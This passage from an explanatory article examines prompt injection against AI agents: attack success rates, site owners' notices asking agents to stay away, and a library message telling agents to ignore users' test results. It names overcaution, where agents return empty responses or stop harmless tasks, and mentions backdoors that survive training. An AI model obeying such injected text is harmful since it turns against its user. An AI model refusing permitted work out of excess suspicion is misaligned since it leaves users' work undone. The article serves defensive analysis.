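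Google is harder to compare because the big developers disclose different things. VentureBeat found that Anthropic used several named outside and internal tests, OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, and Google published a model card with a separate report on its safety framework. A recent figure for a Google model comes from Anthropic's model card, which reports tests run by Gray Swan. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 9.2 percent of attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded within 15 attempts, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

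None of the companies treats the problem as finished. OpenAI, according to The Decoder, has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### When an owner asks agents to stay away

Some text aimed at agents is a sincere request, such as a baker's note above a bread recipe that says "AI agents are not welcome here." Any human visitor would understand the request, but an agent receives it as text on a web page, just as it would receive malicious instructions. Training agents to ignore malicious instructions may therefore also teach them to ignore requests like the baker's.

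Suppose a user asks an agent to compare five bread recipes and one of them carries this notice. The agent could obey the notice and compare the other four. That would respect the baker's wishes, and the user would lose very little. But if agents always obeyed such notices, anyone able to post a comment on a page could make agents skip it. A seller could do this to a rival by putting the notice in a review of the rival's product. Site operators wrote most of the messages that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, so an agent that assumed a notice came from the site's owner would usually be right, but not always.

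The agent could instead ignore the notice and use all five recipes. This removes the off switch but leaves owners without a polite way to refuse, so some would try harsher methods, as Bailey did.

Telling the user is usually the better choice. Developers want models to treat what they read as information, and the baker's objection is useful information. The agent can report that one recipe's owner doesn't want AI agents to use it, and let the user decide whether to open the page themselves. Some agents already do something like this with hostile text, as Claude Code did with the jqwik message.

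An agent that works overnight may have nobody to tell. It could leave the page out and say so in its final report, since a missing recipe is easier to fix than an ignored refusal. The default has to depend on the task, though, because leaving the page out would be a poor choice if it were the only source of urgent medical information.

An agent's response should also depend on the request in the notice. Owners can ask agents to stay away from their own page or software, but they have no say over the user's property and so no authority to order the deletion of the user's files. The milder message in jqwik 1.10.1 combines a request that agents not use the library with an instruction to ignore the user's test results. An agent can pass on the request, but it should refuse the instruction.

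Anthropic's public guidance for developers covers related problems. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on approvals, for people who approve an agent's steps as it works or set approval rules in advance. A company could use such rules to decide how its agent treats owners' notices, so that the model doesn't have to decide on every page. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists text pasted into a user's message among the things that developers may need to handle. Pasted text arrives from the user but may contain a stranger's words, so where text arrived is not always enough to determine whose instruction it is.

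Agents could respect owners' refusals more easily if the refusals didn't arrive as ordinary text. An agent's software can check robots.txt before the model reads a page. The site controls the file, which sits at a fixed address, so a commenter can't normally change it. The file can allow or refuse a visit, but it can't instruct an agent to delete anything. However, it works only if AI companies cooperate, and many protesters doubt that they will. It also doesn't help someone like Link, whose objection concerns people running his library on their own computers.

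### When caution does the saboteur's work

An agent that is too suspicious fails its user even if no one hijacks it. Reco, a security company, ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and gave the two models nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.8, which usually pointed out the injected instruction and explained why it would not follow it.

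An empty response and an explanation both keep the attacker from taking control, but only the explanation lets the user deal with the problem. Tom's operator spent twelve hours looking for the cause of a silent failure. Someone who wanted to keep agents off a website might be happy with an empty response. Reco tested only hostile material, so its figures don't show how often either model returns an empty response to harmless text.

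False alarms could be a larger problem than attacks because harmless text is so much more common. To extend the invented example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless items. An agent that reads 500 harmless items has a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If one page in 124,000 is hostile, the classifier would raise about 124 false alarms for each hostile page. If each alarm stopped the task, the defence would do far more damage than the attacks.

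Suspicion can also make an agent reject true claims. Zhan and colleagues gave their agents pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded. The agents rejected 14.5 percent of the true claims with cautious wording, such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8 percent of those with confident wording. The wording made little difference to how well they spotted false claims.

A low rate of successful attacks may come from an agent that barely does its job. In the maze test, Llama 3 entered the circle in just 5.6 percent of runs. But it read enough to make a real attempt in only eight runs, and it entered the circle in seven of those. The researchers therefore treat the model as untested rather than robust.

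Developers know that agents can stop too soon. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 includes advice for when "a turn ends before the work is done", and it also covers "caution that builds up". Both can have causes unrelated to hostile text, but any training that makes a model warier of what it reads could make them more common. Developers therefore need to test whether agents finish harmless tasks as well as whether they resist attacks.

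### Whether safety training includes protest messages

AI companies don't publish the attacks they use in safety training, so outsiders can't tell how many resemble protests. Models have probably been trained on some protest messages as ordinary text, because Common Crawl contains them and the press and security companies have quoted the best-known ones. Training on a message as one of billions of documents is different from training a model to respond to it during a task.

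A model trained only on examples of theft and destruction might learn to recognize hostile text by its requests for passwords, payments or file deletion. It could then miss sabotage that takes the form of a polite request from a real maintainer to disregard a failed test. Adding protest messages to the training set would help, but if every example rewarded the model for ignoring the author, it could learn to dismiss all owners' wishes. The set would also need honest notices that the agent should report and ordinary instructions that it should follow, such as the build commands in a project's AGENTS.md file.

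Developers can collect public messages such as Link's for this purpose at no cost. The benefit is limited if models learn only the wording, since the next protester can write something different.

Sabotage could also undermine safety training through the data a model learns from before that training, but known protest material does not resemble the backdoors that survived later training in Hu and colleagues' experiment. For now, sabotage is more likely to affect safety training indirectly, by leading developers to make agents more cautious in response to hostile text. Agents that become too cautious leave some of their users' work unfinished.
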